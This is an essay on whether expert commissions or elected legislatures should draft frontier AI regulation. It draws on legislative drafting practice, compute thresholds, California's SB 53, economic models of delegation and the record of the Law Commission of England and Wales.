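# Who should draft the rules for frontier AI: expert commissions or legislatures

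## How laws are drafted, and who is drafting them for frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several governments have tried to write rules for the companies that build these models. Elected legislators and their staff can draft such rules, and so can expert commissions, whose unelected members are chosen for their knowledge. Many countries combine the two, with experts giving advice or writing a first draft and politicians revising the text and voting on it.

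The choice between experts and legislators is less stark than it sounds, because members of the legislature mostly do not write the laws themselves, at least in London and Washington.

### From an aim to a text

In Britain, a department that wants a new law first bids for a slot in the coming session of Parliament, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). The cabinet committee that manages the slots usually receives about twice as many bids as it has room for. Ministers must also agree on the policy. The department may send drafting instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the government lawyers who write bills, only after both steps. Counsel send back draft clauses and the department comments on them, and this repeats until both sides agree on a final version. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel has around 50 lawyers to do this work.

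The US Congress has no cabinet to settle the aim, so any member or committee can start the process by taking an idea to a drafting office inside the legislature. An attorney there has to understand the problem, its legal setting and what the member wants, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. The House office grew out of a 1916 experiment that Columbia University offered to Congress, and its Senate counterpart dates from 1919. Both serve either party and keep what members tell them confidential. Some drafts need little more than formatting, while others take teams of experienced attorneys months, as Ballou (2020), the head of the House office, told a House committee. The Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024) reports that his office had 68 attorneys, 45% more than when he took over in 2016.

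*The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) reports that the attorneys in these two offices write the text of most federal legislation, and that members of Congress almost never read it, reading other documents that staff prepare for them instead. The two law professors relied on confidential interviews with people in Congress's nonpartisan offices. Because these people have some reason to overrate their own part, the professors also interviewed twenty partisan staffers from outside those offices. After Congress enacts a law, another staff office rearranges it into the US Code, the official compilation, and at times adds provisions.

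Elected members become involved again when a bill is amended, in committee and on the floor, though the drafting offices write amendments too. These steps don't always happen in the same order. "Sometimes a bill is conferenced before it is introduced," Ballou told the Library of Congress, meaning that the two chambers sometimes reach their final agreement before the formal process begins. The members themselves adopt the law, apart from the signature of a president or the assent of a monarch.

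Legislatures usually leave an act's numbers, forms and test methods to another body by delegating to it the power to make binding rules. In Britain, ministers typically use this power to issue statutory instruments, the detailed orders that make an act work from day to day. Changing an act takes another act, whereas an agency can change its own rule without one.

Elected politicians set a law's aim and vote on it, and appointed specialists do most of the writing in between. These specialists are lawyers, and both congressional drafting offices require them to hold a law degree. A legislature that drafts its own frontier AI rules therefore already relies on legal experts. The open questions are whether it also needs people who understand AI models, and how much power to give them.

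### Advising, proposing, deciding

A commission can hold any of three powers, and the question of who should draft comes out differently for each.

The weakest power given to experts is the power to advise. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked a group of researchers for guidance. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gave lawmakers principles and took no side on any particular bill. About a month after the final version came out, State Senator Scott Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature still did the drafting, but the experts informed it and perhaps made it willing to propose more.

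Some commissions have the power to draft a finished text themselves. The Law Commission of England and Wales, a standing body that reviews areas of law, often attaches a draft bill to its reports, and Parliament can pass the bill, amend it or take no action. How much of a commission's wording survives depends on the voting rule. Legislators may be free to amend the text, or they may face an up-or-down vote, in which they must accept or reject all of it.

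Some expert bodies make binding rules. Congress set a threshold in statute that subjects American banks with $250 billion or more in assets to heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, whose governors the president appoints. The Federal Reserve writes the stricter standards for those banks. Congress therefore drafted the threshold, and appointed specialists drafted and decided much of what the rules require of the banks it covers.

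### What the rules cover

Frontier AI still has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, defined it relatively, as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Such a definition never goes out of date, but a company would have trouble telling from it whether it has legal duties. A list of named models would be clearer but would go out of date. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among their examples of frontier models, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

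Lawmakers have tended to use a compute threshold, a total amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$, ten times as many, until President Trump revoked it.

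Above the line, the most common duty is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will watch for and what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have such frameworks. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each one calls for stronger security and tighter release controls when a model reaches a capability threshold. Developers do much of the testing for these thresholds themselves or pay contractors to do it. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted independent testing, but outside testers could face a ban or legal action under the companies' terms of service. Incident reports cover what goes wrong after release. According to a California Legislature (2025) analysis, SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical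 safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Each duty leaves the drafter with substantive choices that look clerical. For incident reports, the drafter has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who can read it. A broad definition of an incident buries serious reports under trivial ones, and a narrow one can miss incidents nobody expected. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow definition and widening it as reports come in.

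### Why count arithmetic?

Compute serves as a proxy for capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues compared four things that a threshold could measure: the size of the developer, the cost of the model (including compute), the model's test results, and its reach among users. Test results and reach are more closely related to the harms that lawmakers worry about. But a developer can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. A compute threshold therefore allows legal duties to begin while the model is unfinished, which a threshold based on test scores could not do. SB 53, for example, covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

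Training-compute thresholds still face serious objections. Better algorithms can achieve the same ability with less computation. Developers can also raise a model's ability after training, by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that would take $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps $10^{24}$ in a model that uses more computation when it runs. The second model would fall below both the European and American thresholds. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed imposes any duty based on computation after training.

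Reported compute figures are also hard to check. Data center operators could in principle confirm how much computing a developer used, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of verifying the figure a company reports. Bommasani and colleagues recall an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies did nothing visible and outsiders could not tell whether they had to. They conclude that compute works best as a simple first filter and that no law should rely on it alone.

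### Why these rules are hard to write

The obvious difficulty is how quickly the evidence changes. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. In those three months, the evidence that AI models could help novices work toward biological or chemical weapons had grown enough that they added new passages on it.

Much of that evidence came from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published test results on their own models, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Drafters in a legislature have few other sources. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, developers scored only 15% on average for information about what happens to models once people use them.

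Experts disagree about the risks. In 2025, the international scientific report on AI safety, which 96 specialists prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. It found growing but unclear evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control, which some experts placed decades away and others within months. The evidence has changed since then, but drafters cannot wait for experts to agree. One option is to leave the question to those who apply the law. The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", so the company must first judge what is foreseeable, and a court may do so later.

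### Four yardsticks

Comparing expert drafting with legislative drafting requires a standard for good drafting. The most obvious is technical quality, meaning whether the text achieves its aim in words that fit what it regulates. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel wants law that is necessary, clear, coherent, effective and accessible. Researchers can assess quality by counting later corrections and court disputes over meaning, or by asking specialists to grade the definitions.

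*Mind The Gap* (2026) finds several kinds of error in the definitions used in AI rules and blames them on the absence of computer scientists and engineers from the drafting. One example is the OECD's definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The paper considers this adequate for a simple predictive model but too thin for AI agents, which act through other software. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words, and the legislature passed it after some of the world's best-known AI researchers had advised the state. The example is weaker evidence for the paper's diagnosis than it seems, because the OECD wrote the definition before AI agents had matured, and the definition's age may also explain the misfit. Counting errors also doesn't show whether a law's aim is good, since a law with no drafting errors can carry out a bad policy.

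A rule is legitimate when people have reason to accept it. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in making the rule and whom they answer to, and output legitimacy depends on how well the rule works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) emphasizes input, arguing that people treat power as rightful when rules come from sources they believe speak for them, and that good performance alone is not enough. Surveys can measure acceptance, and public records show who took part and who can dismiss the rule-makers, but both can mislead. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that does not show that they want Congress, or a commission, to write them. Records can mislead because members of Congress answer to voters for statutes that, if Cross and Gluck are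 right, they have almost never read.

Capture happens when a rule-maker comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Researchers can trace money, jobs and meetings, or compare the final text with what companies asked for, but a match proves little. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic among the supporters, two technology trade groups as opponents, and three more business associations as opposed unless it was amended. Because industry was divided, whether it got its way on that bill depends on which companies and associations are counted.

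Legislatures are also vulnerable to interest groups. Cross and Gluck see Congress's nonpartisan offices as a protection against these groups, but the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014) notes that House rules do not generally require members to use the House's drafting office, so a member can introduce a bill that a lobbyist wrote. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, complained in late 2026 that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians in Congress who pass those laws.

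Durability is how long a rule keeps working. The time until repeal or major amendment is easy to measure, but it can understate or overstate how well a rule was drafted to last. Executive Order 14110 lasted about fifteen months and ended because the presidency changed hands, so its short life is little evidence about its drafting. The EU's compute threshold has stood since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so it would count as a success by this measure. Yet the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that pace held, the largest training runs grew roughly 25-fold between August 2024 and December 2026 while the threshold stayed the same. Article 51(3) of the Act allows for updates to the threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes, supplies no formula for them.

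### Who holds the pen now

In the European Union, thirteen independent experts wrote the general-purpose AI code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. In California, the legislature wrote SB 53 with advice from the governor's expert group, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. In Brazil, a commission of jurists wrote the first text of the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, for the Senate. The Chamber of Deputies was still working on its own version in June 2026 (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*) and still had the bill in November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). In China, groups of legal scholars have published model AI laws, while government agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration write rules that bind companies. In Washington, members of Congress and their staff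 draft the bills. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens in both chambers, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a bipartisan House draft. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a commission to help Congress decide what to write.

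## Theory: when handing the drafting to experts should help

The EU, California and Brazil took a similar risk when they brought experts into the drafting. The experts knew more about AI than the legislators did, but they may also have wanted somewhat different rules. A simple economic model of this trade-off gives fairly exact conditions under which a legislature should delegate the drafting. The model leaves out much of what political philosophers care about, including whether the legislature can legitimately delegate it at all.

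### Asking an expert, or letting the expert decide

Suppose a legislature must decide how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). The right answer depends on facts the legislature lacks, such as how much a model would help a novice build a weapon. As far as the legislators know, the answer is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

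An expert knows the facts but always wants a slightly stricter rule than the legislature would want if it knew them too. The difference, $b$, is the expert's bias. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an expert who wants laxer rules. An expert can be biased in this sense without being corrupt, as when a biologist worries more about pandemics than most voters do.

A legislature that acts alone picks 0.5, the middle of the scale, and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

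The legislature could instead ask the expert and then decide for itself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this case. Suppose $b = 0.1$. If legislators took every number at face value, the expert would report a number 0.1 too high. Legislators would expect this and subtract 0.1, the expert would add more to make up for it, and nobody could trust a precise number. The expert can credibly report only whether the right answer is below or above 0.3. The legislature then sets the rule at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the range it heard. The dividing line is 0.3 because an expert who knows that the answer is exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so has no reason to lie.

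With $N$ possible messages, the legislature's expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3},$$

which comes to 0.031 for two messages and a bias of 0.1. An expert with a smaller bias can say more. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, list the cutoffs: a third message becomes credible once $b$ falls below 1/12, and a fourth below 1/24. At 1/4 or more, no message is credible and the advice is worthless.

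Finally, the legislature could let the expert choose. The expert then sets every rule 0.1 too strict, and the loss is $0.1^2$, or 0.010, a third of the loss from asking for advice. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, shows that in this example delegation beats advice whenever the advice carries any information. Advice turns the expert's exact knowledge into a vague message, which leads to some large errors, and squaring makes large errors add disproportionately to the loss. Delegation uses all of the expert's knowledge, and the only error is the constant 0.1.

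| Expert's bias | Legislature acts alone | Takes advice | Delegates fully | Delegates with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

In the row for 0.27, the expert's interests are too different from the legislature's for the legislature to believe anything the expert says, yet the legislature still does better by letting the expert decide than by deciding without the expert's information. At 0.30, letting the expert decide is no longer better.

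The last column shows a compromise that Ottaviani takes from the economist Bengt Holmström, in which the legislature lets the expert choose any rule up to a ceiling of $1-b$. At a bias of 0.30 the ceiling is 0.7, and the loss drops from 0.090 to 0.054, which is lower than if the legislature acted alone. A statute that fixes a maximum duty and leaves the details to an agency works roughly like this. But the legislature must know the bias to put the ceiling in the right place, and commissioners don't usually disclose theirs. Jain and Roy find that when a legislature can commit itself to such a limit, the most useful thing it can learn is that the conflict is large, because it then knows when to take away the experts' discretion.

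### How much bias is too much

The general rule, from Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, is that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In the example this takes one line of algebra. If the right answer could lie anywhere in an interval of width $W$, acting alone costs $W^2/12$ on average and full delegation costs $b^2$, so delegation wins while

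$$b < \frac{W}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.29\,W.$$

If the interval doubles in width, the legislature can put up with twice the bias.

Few subjects are as uncertain as frontier AI, but that uncertainty strengthens the case for expert drafting only where experts know more than legislators. The model assumes that the expert knows the answer, whereas the specialists behind Bengio's international report were divided over loss of control. Suppose the right rule depends on two unrelated things, one that experts know and one that nobody knows. The second adds the same loss whoever decides, so it drops out of the comparison, and the $W$ in the formula covers only what experts know and legislators don't. An expert who knows no more than anyone else brings a bias and no information. *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert* (Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty, 2014) studies experts who know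 only part of the answer and finds that giving them authority can be a mistake.

With AI, the people who know the most tend to have the largest stake, because much of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from the companies' own tests. In an invented example, a company scientist knows everything relevant ($W = 1$) and has a bias of 0.27, while an academic knows facts that span only half the range ($W = 0.5$) and has a bias of 0.05. Delegating to the scientist improves on acting alone by $1/12 - 0.27^2$, about 0.010, and delegating to the academic improves on it by $0.25/12 - 0.05^2$, about 0.018. The less knowledgeable expert is the better choice here, though modest changes to the numbers would flip the result. Dessein also identifies cases where giving control to an intermediary is best. For frontier AI, that might be a panel that questions company scientists but doesn't employ any.

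Other work reverses Dessein's ranking of delegation over advice by changing what the expert knows or how the expert learns it. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to investigate. An expert with the final say learns whatever helps in making their own preferred choice. If the legislature may discount the advice, the expert sometimes has reason to investigate questions that are equally useful to both, and in those cases advice does better than delegation. This seems closer to an AI commission's situation than the textbook version, since the commission has to decide which harms to study before it can write anything about them. *Informational control and organizational design* covers a decision-maker who can limit how precise the expert's information is without seeing the information itself. Advice then does better than delegation when the two sides' interests differ only slightly,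 because a less informed expert has less information to withhold.

Delegation also helps more with rules that set numbers than with licensing decisions, because its advantage depends on the decision being a point on a scale. When the choice is yes or no, such as whether an agency should approve a new model, informative advice can lead to the same outcome as handing over the authority.

### What an up-or-down vote buys

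Delegation in the model is binding. If the legislature could subtract 0.1 from the expert's rule, it would, and the expert would anticipate this and go back to sending coarse messages. So a commission that hands over a finished bill, however long or polished, is still only giving advice, in the economists' sense, if legislators are free to amend it.

An up-or-down vote gives drafters more power than an advisory role but less than full delegation. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why the US House of Representatives so often gives up its right to amend what its committees propose. They were writing about committees of elected members, but the reasoning applies to any body that must work to become informed. In their model, a committee first decides whether to do the work of learning the facts. The legislature can see whether the committee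 has done so, but not what it learned. The committee then proposes a bill, and the legislature either amends it freely or chooses between the bill and the status quo.

When the legislature can amend freely, the outcome is on average exactly what the legislature wants. The committee would have to do the studying without any tilt in its favor, so it often doesn't study. With a bias of 0.1, the committee will learn the facts only if the effort is at most 0.053 (in the same units as the losses). Under an up-or-down vote, that limit rises to 0.088. If the effort is 0.07, nobody learns the facts under free amendment and the legislature loses 0.083, whereas under an up-or-down vote the committee learns them and the legislature loses 0.015.

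In this example, the legislature does better with an up-or-down vote even if the committee would have done the work anyway. Its loss is 0.015, compared with 0.031 when the committee is informed and the legislature can freely amend the bill. About 0.010 of the 0.015 comes from letting the committee have its way on average. The remaining 0.005 comes from cases where the status quo is already close to what the legislature would choose, so the committee cannot get its preferred bill through and its proposal reveals less about the facts.

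As the bias grows, the loss grows faster than the benefit. In the example, the legislature does better with an up-or-down vote when the bias is below about 0.16 and worse when it is above about 0.20. Between the two, the vote helps only if the committee would otherwise not study the issue.

These figures agree with Dessein's finding that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. At a bias of 0.1, the legislature loses 0.015 with an up-or-down vote, against 0.010 with full delegation, because the committee has to change its bills so that they pass. The veto does give the committee slightly more reason to study (0.088 against 0.083), because an ignorant committee with full authority can still aim at its own favorite outcome, while an ignorant committee facing a vote gets nothing it wants.

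Gilligan and Krehbiel make two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that the status quo is the legislature's best guess at the right policy. The further the status quo lies from what legislators want, the more a committee can demand, because legislators would rather accept a slanted bill than keep a bad law. A Congress that regards the lack of federal law on frontier AI as intolerable would be in a weak position if it could not amend an expert bill. The second is that the legislature gives up its power to amend before it sees the bill. The House doesn't do this, as they concede, because its Rules Committee sets the terms of debate after the bill is ready. They point to precedents, standing rules and party leaders with reputations to protect as partial substitutes. A statute can bind the legislature more firmly, as Congress has done for closing military bases.

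Their real-world evidence is thin. They show that the House restricted amendments more and more from the 1870s on, as the economy changed fast and legislators faced unfamiliar subjects. This fits the model, but the growth of strong parties at the time could also explain it. A more telling case is the energy bill of the late 1970s, which Congress passed after several sessions had failed to pass one. The House set up a special energy committee with its own staff, which made it easier to learn about the subject, and gave it more moderate members than many of the standing committees, which reduced the bias. It also let only that committee offer amendments on the floor. All three changes happened at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped the bill pass.

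### Commissions as small legislatures

So far I have treated the expert as one person, but a commission has members who disagree, limited time to debate, and someone who must write the draft. In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz and Scott (1995) studied how these conditions affect the text that two American bodies produce. The American Law Institute is a group of lawyers, judges and academics who choose their own members and publish organized statements of case law for courts to follow. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws also consists of lawyers, judges and academics, but state governors appoint them, and they write statutes for the states to adopt. The two bodies jointly wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs much of American business.

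Lawyers tended to treat both bodies as disinterested experts. Schwartz and Scott treated them as legislatures without voters, and asked what texts their members' preferences and procedures would produce. They predict, first, a strong bias toward the status quo. The Institute's timetable makes this easy to believe, since its full membership meets for one week a year and discusses any subject for at most a day and a half, which is too short to judge a sweeping reform. Second, these bodies will often write abstract rules that leave the real decisions to judges. Third, when they do write clear, precise rules, it is usually because one dominant interest group influenced the process, and the rules usually suit that group. So when several strong interests conflict, we should expect a vague standard or no reform.

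On frontier AI, the status quo is largely what the companies already do under their own safety frameworks. A commission with the bias that Schwartz and Scott describe would probably write those frameworks into law and stop there. By their third prediction, "reasonable precautions" is the sort of phrase a deadlocked commission produces, while an exact number may have been chosen to suit a particular group. But a law may also include an exact number so that companies know whether it applies to them, so a precise rule is at most a reason to check who took part in the drafting.

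The theory rests more on logic than on data. Schwartz and Scott call their conclusions tentative and their evidence, all of it from business law, mostly anecdote and impression. Testing the conclusions properly requires the record of other expert bodies. Schwartz and Scott also exempt subjects where people agree on the underlying values and no one stands to win or lose much. They think expert drafters are useful to state legislatures on those subjects, but that expert bodies try to regulate considerably more than those.

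### The case for elected drafters

All of these models count any departure from the legislature's preferences as a loss, but none includes an argument for using those preferences as the standard. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offered one in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People disagree in good faith about justice and rights, he argued, but still need one common law. A vote in a large elected assembly is a respectful way to settle on one, because it gives each citizen's view equal weight and doesn't treat anyone's judgment as too poor to count. On this view, a legislature should be large and varied, even though that makes it slow and quarrelsome, because it should contain the disagreements that exist outside it. Waldron also put great weight on the exact words of a statute, because members who share no common purpose have still voted on the same text, and often that text is all they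 have agreed on.

He mainly objected to judges striking down statutes. He would have no need to object to a commission that drafts a bill for legislators to amend. Limiting legislators to an up-or-down vote is harder to reconcile with his view, because members who agree with most of the text can't vote separately on the rest. Letting a commission make binding rules is harder still.

Waldron's argument is about input legitimacy, while defenders of expert bodies lean more on output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, the political scientist who introduced the distinction, described the two as government by the people and government for the people. Output legitimacy suits a central bank fairly well, since everyone can see inflation, but it suits rules against AI catastrophes badly. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year without a rule and a 0.5% chance with one. The chance of getting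 through ten years safely is then about 90% without the rule and 95% with it. Even if the experts had halved the danger, the public would learn almost nothing from a safe decade about whether they had done a good job.

A common compromise is for elected legislators to choose the goals and for experts to decide how to reach them. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose society's aims and largely leave others to work out how to achieve them. This sounds sensible for frontier AI, where the legislature would decide that AI must not help anyone cause a mass-casualty attack and experts would work out which models need safeguards.

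Their first task would be to set a threshold. How likely must it be that a model is dangerous before the law requires safeguards? Let $p$ be that probability, $M$ the harm if a dangerous model goes out unprotected, and $F$ the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worth it when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a model needs safeguards once its chance of being dangerous exceeds 1%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two experts can therefore agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether it needs safeguards. Estimating that chance takes expertise, but choosing between ratios of 99 and 9 means weighing lives against delayed medicines or lost income, and a virologist has no special authority on that.

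Definitions involve similar choices. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Experts can say how many incidents of each size to expect, but they can't determine by measurement whether the cutoff should be 50 people or 500, or whether $1 billion in damage should be treated like 50 deaths or serious injuries. An expert who sets these cutoffs has chosen an end, and in the delegation model the expert's bias is the difference between that choice and the one the legislature would have made.

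One fix is for the legislature to set the ratio and the experts to do the estimating. This helps, but legislators rarely know what ratio they want until they see the consequences of each option. Experts could show them the number of models covered and the estimated risk at each setting. But the experts would then be giving advice again, and an expert who wants strict rules can understate the burden of the strict options.

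### The experts' answer

Defenders of expert drafting can answer that these arguments compare real experts with idealized legislatures. If Cross and Gluck are right about how little members of Congress read, the careful collective choice of words that Waldron admired mostly happens among staff. Ottaviani points out that a client who follows advice without question has in effect delegated the decision. A legislature that passes a commission's draft unread has also delegated the decision, and might have done better to delegate openly and set a cap.

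Legislators also have biases. The models count only the legislature's interests, but the legislature represents voters, and elections or campaign money can lead members away from what voters would want if they knew the facts. If that bias is 0.2 on the scale, the public's loss when the legislature acts alone is 0.083 plus 0.040, or 0.123. If an expert with a bias of 0.3 relative to the public drafted the rules instead, the loss would be 0.090, even though the legislature should avoid that expert according to the model.

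The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in his 1997 essay *Is Government Too Political?* that independent bodies suit technical questions that need a long view. He suggested tax policy as a candidate, with elected politicians keeping the broad choices about values. Frontier AI fits the technical and long-term criteria better than tax does, but this division of work suits it badly until someone puts the broad choices into a form that experts could apply, such as a stated ratio of missed dangers to false alarms.

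Experts can also reply that delegation is democratic, because a majority votes for it and a later majority can repeal it. This is true in Britain, where one act of Parliament can undo another. It is less true in the United States, where a president who likes the experts' rules can veto the repeal. Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to take back a power it gave away by a simple majority.

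## Counts: how often law-reform commissions' proposals become law

Law-reform commissions, the standing bodies that review areas of law, have given legislatures expert proposals for about sixty years. In the terms of the delegation models, their role is only advisory. Their implementation rate, the share of their reports that become law, is a rough measure of how often expert drafts succeed when legislatures are free to reject them.

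### The record in England and Wales

The Law Commission of England and Wales published 262 law-reform reports between 1965, when Parliament created it, and 31 March 2026, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Governments have implemented 171 of them in whole or in part, which is 65%. They have accepted another 25 without yet acting on them, accepted 6 and then dropped them, rejected 31 and left 19 without an answer. Other work has superseded 11 more. (These categories add up to 263, one more than the total.)

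The rate moves a good deal with the choice of what to count.

| Successes | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 171 reports implemented in whole or part | All 262 reports | 65% |
| The same 171 | 232 reports, leaving out the unanswered and superseded ones | 74% |
| The same 171 | 208 reports that ministers have implemented, rejected or dropped | 82% |
| About 135 reports that the Commission lists simply as "implemented" | All 262 reports | 52% |

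Unlike the first row, the second allows for the time a government needs to implement a report. But more than half of the reports that the Commission lists as pending came out in 2020 or earlier, and two date from 2007, including one on what cohabiting couples owe each other when they separate. After nineteen years, it is hard to tell whether a report is still under consideration or has been rejected. Some reports listed as pending have been rejected, such as the Commission's 2021 report on when online shoppers become the owners of what they buy. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) explains that the previous government decided against that reform because it would have required a radical change in how online orders are processed.

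The Commission also counts some reports as "implemented" when their proposals have not taken effect as law. According to its footnote, the label includes reports that ministers have accepted and are still putting into law. The list also gives this status to a 1990 report on the grounds for divorce. Parliament enacted that reform in 1996, but no government ever brought it into force. The only measure listed for a report on trustees who exempt themselves from liability is a minister's written answer to Parliament.

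### From scoping to draft bill

The Commission has a chair, who must be a senior judge, and four other commissioners. The 1965 Act requires those four to be judges, practising lawyers or university law teachers. The commissioners choose topics for a programme that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the Commission, must approve. Other ministers can also refer topics.

Staff begin a project by talking to specialists and interest groups, and the commissioners then agree a plan. Scoping work determines what the project will cover. Next the Commission publishes a consultation paper with provisional proposals, analyzes the responses and decides its final policy. If the reform needs an act, it instructs Parliamentary Counsel to write a bill. The final report usually includes the bill, an analysis of the responses and an assessment of the reform's impact.

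The process takes years. The Ministry of Justice asked for a review of arbitration law in March 2021, and the Commission consulted twice and reported in September 2023. A first bill did not pass before the 2024 session ended. A second bill became the Arbitration Act 2025, which took effect that August, almost four and a half years after the request.

The Commission had 83 people at the end of March 2026, most of them lawyers and research assistants. It cost about £7.3 million in 2025–26, or roughly £400,000 for each of the 18 projects under way. That is cheap compared with most public bodies, but the money pays for legal expertise. Commissioners don't need to know the industry a reform affects, so technical knowledge has to come from consultation. The Commission's record is therefore better evidence about expert lawyers than about a panel of AI researchers.

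### Why fewer reports became law

The share of reports implemented fell each decade, from 96% for those published from 1965 to 1974 to 85%, 83%, 72%, and then 50% for 2005 to 2014. The legal scholar Shona Wilson Stark calculated these rates, which Jolley (2019) reports in *Independence and Implementation*. They include partly implemented reports, as well as consolidations (acts that restate existing law in one place) and repeals of obsolete statutes.

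The decline looks real, and not just a result of recent reports having had less time to be implemented. The 2026 list shows 25 of the 47 law-reform reports from 2005 to 2014 (53%) as implemented in whole or part, compared with 32 of 34 from the first decade. The later group's rate has barely risen despite more than ten further years.

Jolley, a senior lawyer at the Commission, thinks the early success had several causes. Gerald Gardiner, the first Lord Chancellor to deal with the Commission, had proposed the idea himself, and obvious defects in the law had piled up. The Commission's bills also had less competition because governments passed less legislation. The number of pages of new law nearly tripled between 1965 and 2005. Later, the Lord Chancellor also became Secretary of State for Justice, and junior ministers changed often. Terence Etherton, who chaired the Commission from 2006, dealt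 with four of them in fifteen months.

A lack of parliamentary time, the usual explanation for delay, doesn't fully explain it. *Implementation of Law Reform Proposals in the United Kingdom* (Teasdale 2021) quotes former commissioner Andrew Burrows, who pointed to research showing that Commission bills used very little time on the floor of either House. In his view, the delay arose because departments fight over slots for their own policies, and reform of trust or partnership law wins no votes.

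### The repairs of 2008 to 2010

The House of Lords acted first, starting a trial in 2008 of a separate procedure for uncontroversial Commission bills, in practice those that the front benches of all parties support in principle. A committee holds the second-reading debate outside the main chamber, a special committee then examines the bill, and the last stages take place as usual. Commission bills can therefore proceed without competing with the government's main program for time. The Lords made the procedure permanent in October 2010, and twelve bills have now used it.

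Jolley says almost everyone considers the procedure a success, and several of the bills, such as one on capital and income in trusts, would have had little chance without it. But bills must be uncontroversial to qualify, which excludes a great deal. When the Lords debated an inheritance bill in 2013 that left out the Commission's proposals on cohabiting couples, Lord Marks complained that Parliament was passing the easy parts and avoiding the rest. A bill on frontier AI that divided the parties or the companies would not qualify.

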